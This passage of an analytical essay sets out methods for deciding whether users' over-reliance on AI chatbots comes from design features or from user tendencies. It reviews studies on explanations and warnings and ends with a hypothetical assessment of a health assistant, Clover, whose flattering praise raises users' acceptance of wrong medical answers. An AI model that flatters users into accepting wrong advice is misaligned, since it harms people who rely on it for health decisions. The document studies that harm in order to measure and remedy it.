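| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw an argument for the answer. Seeing arguments on both sides helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, so the two-sided version is a good candidate for the sixth criterion. Compared with showing only the answer, it raised acceptance of right answers about half as much as the one-sided argument did, and it lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so even the 11-point gap between the last two rows could be chance. The researchers also warn that showing a model's reasoning can create false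 trust, although people who saw the reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than those who saw only the answer.

Other studies disagree about explanations. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations raised accuracy on law-school admission questions to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. The explanations also helped people recover when the AI was wrong. This may be because readers can check an argument about a short passage against the passage itself, but cannot check a car's price or a diagnosis that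 way.

Simple warnings have not worked well. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases and then advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that contradicted their diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. They gave the advice little weight even without the warning, which left little reliance to reduce, so the result may not apply to people who trust ChatGPT. The pop-up alerts about manipulation described earlier worked better, perhaps because they appeared when people needed them.

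The FDA similarly ranks design changes first, then protective features such as alerts, and then written warnings and training, which depend on people remembering them. If a test reveals serious use errors and the manufacturer responds by changing the label, it has to supply data showing that the new label works. A chatbot company that relies on a small-print warning should also need data showing that the warning works.

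The findings about responsibility give some support to the objection about carelessness. If people check the AI's output less when they hold the AI responsible, telling them the company is to blame could make them less careful. But an evaluator can criticise a design and still advise its users to check the output.

### Four verdicts

Once the evidence is in, an evaluator can reach one of four verdicts about the cause.

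| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| **Mainly design** | The feature accounts for at least half of the over-reliance, and its effect is similar for users with and without the tendency |
| **Mainly user tendency** | Changing the design makes little difference in any group, but a trait of the user or the label "AI" makes a large one |
| **Design exploiting a user tendency** | The feature increases over-reliance clearly more among users with the tendency |
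| **Undetermined** | The comparison is missing, unrealistic or too imprecise, or neither cause clearly explains most of the over-reliance |

Either verdict that attributes over-reliance to the design requires the first, second and fourth criteria to be met. The third must also be met if the feature's strength can vary. The threshold of one half is a convention. "Exploiting" describes the effect and does not imply that the company planned it.

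Concluding that over-reliance comes mainly from user tendency requires separate evidence. A small difference in over-reliance between two versions of a chatbot is not enough, because both versions could share the feature that misleads people. Users may trust computers too much, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that people may also follow an AI too readily to avoid responsibility for a decision, which they may do with any chatbot.

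Even if the users most at risk are a small share of a popular chatbot's users, they can still be many people. Voinea and colleagues name children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles as groups whose difficulties a company can expect. For medical devices, the FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, which is enough to reveal an obvious problem but far too few to measure a design effect. Companies may object that few users are at risk, and this objection is stronger when a remedy makes the chatbot worse for everyone else. In that case, there is reason to look for an alternative that keeps most of the benefit.

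### A worked assessment

Clover, a hypothetical health assistant, praises users' plans for dealing with an illness before giving any information. An evaluator suspects that the praise leads people to accept wrong answers.

The praise is an identifiable feature because it comes from one instruction that the company can edit. The evaluator prepares three versions with strong praise, mild praise and no praise. All three have the same facts, length and level of sympathy, so the comparison tests the effect of praise separately from that of warmth.

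The evaluator randomly assigns 800 people to each version. Half of each group scored high beforehand on a questionnaire about deferring to computers. Everyone reads ten of Clover's answers about imaginary patients and decides whether to follow each one. One of the answers is wrong.

| Wrong answers accepted | No praise | Mild praise | Strong praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less deferential users** | 24% | 27% | 32% |
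| **More deferential users** | 36% | 45% | 60% |
| **All users** | 30% | 36% | 46% |

The design effect of strong praise is 16 percentage points (46 − 30), with a plausible range of about 11 to 21. Over-reliance also rises with each increase in praise. People accept 84% of right answers from every version, so praise does not help them follow good advice. Clover therefore meets the first four criteria.

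According to its records, the company had compared versions of Clover and found that strong praise brought people back 6% more often. Nobody had measured whether the praise also made users accept more wrong answers, although research on sycophancy was already public. The company therefore profited from the praise and could have foreseen the harm, but there is no proof that it knew about the harm.

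Users rate Clover 4.3 out of 5 with strong praise and 4.1 with none, so the version without praise keeps most of what they like. It also gets fewer visits, which is a loss for the company but not necessarily for its users.

Every answer carries a warning that Clover can make mistakes. In a separate test without the warning, people accepted 47% of wrong answers from the version with strong praise, so the warning makes almost no difference. Only 2% of users have switched the praise off in the settings. Clover meets the last three criteria as well.

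The design exploits a user tendency, because strong praise adds 24 points among more deferential users and only 8 among the others. The plausible range for this 16-point difference is about 7 to 25. Across all users, praise also adds 16 points, and the company is morally responsible for that increase. These results do not make it responsible for the other 30 of the 46 points, but those are not automatically the users' fault either.

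The legal answer could be different. Praise accounts for 35% (16/46) of the over-reliance, and for 40% among more deferential users. Someone suing over a wrong answer with only statistical evidence would generally have to show more than 50%, though a regulator might still have a case.

If praise had added 16 points in both groups, the main cause would have been undetermined, though the company would still be responsible for those 16 points. With 80 people per version instead of 800, the gap between the groups could plausibly have been anywhere from −13 to 45 points, so the main cause would also have been undetermined. Comparison with a version that refuses to discuss medicine would make the praise look far worse, but that version fails the sixth criterion because nobody would get a right answer from it.

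The obvious remedy is to remove the praise from treatment answers for all users, since identifying the more deferential ones would mean profiling people who came to ask about their health. The company should then repeat the test, because the FDA's guidance also calls for checking that a fix has worked and has not created a new hazard. For example, some users might find Clover cold without the praise and stop asking it about symptoms that need a doctor.
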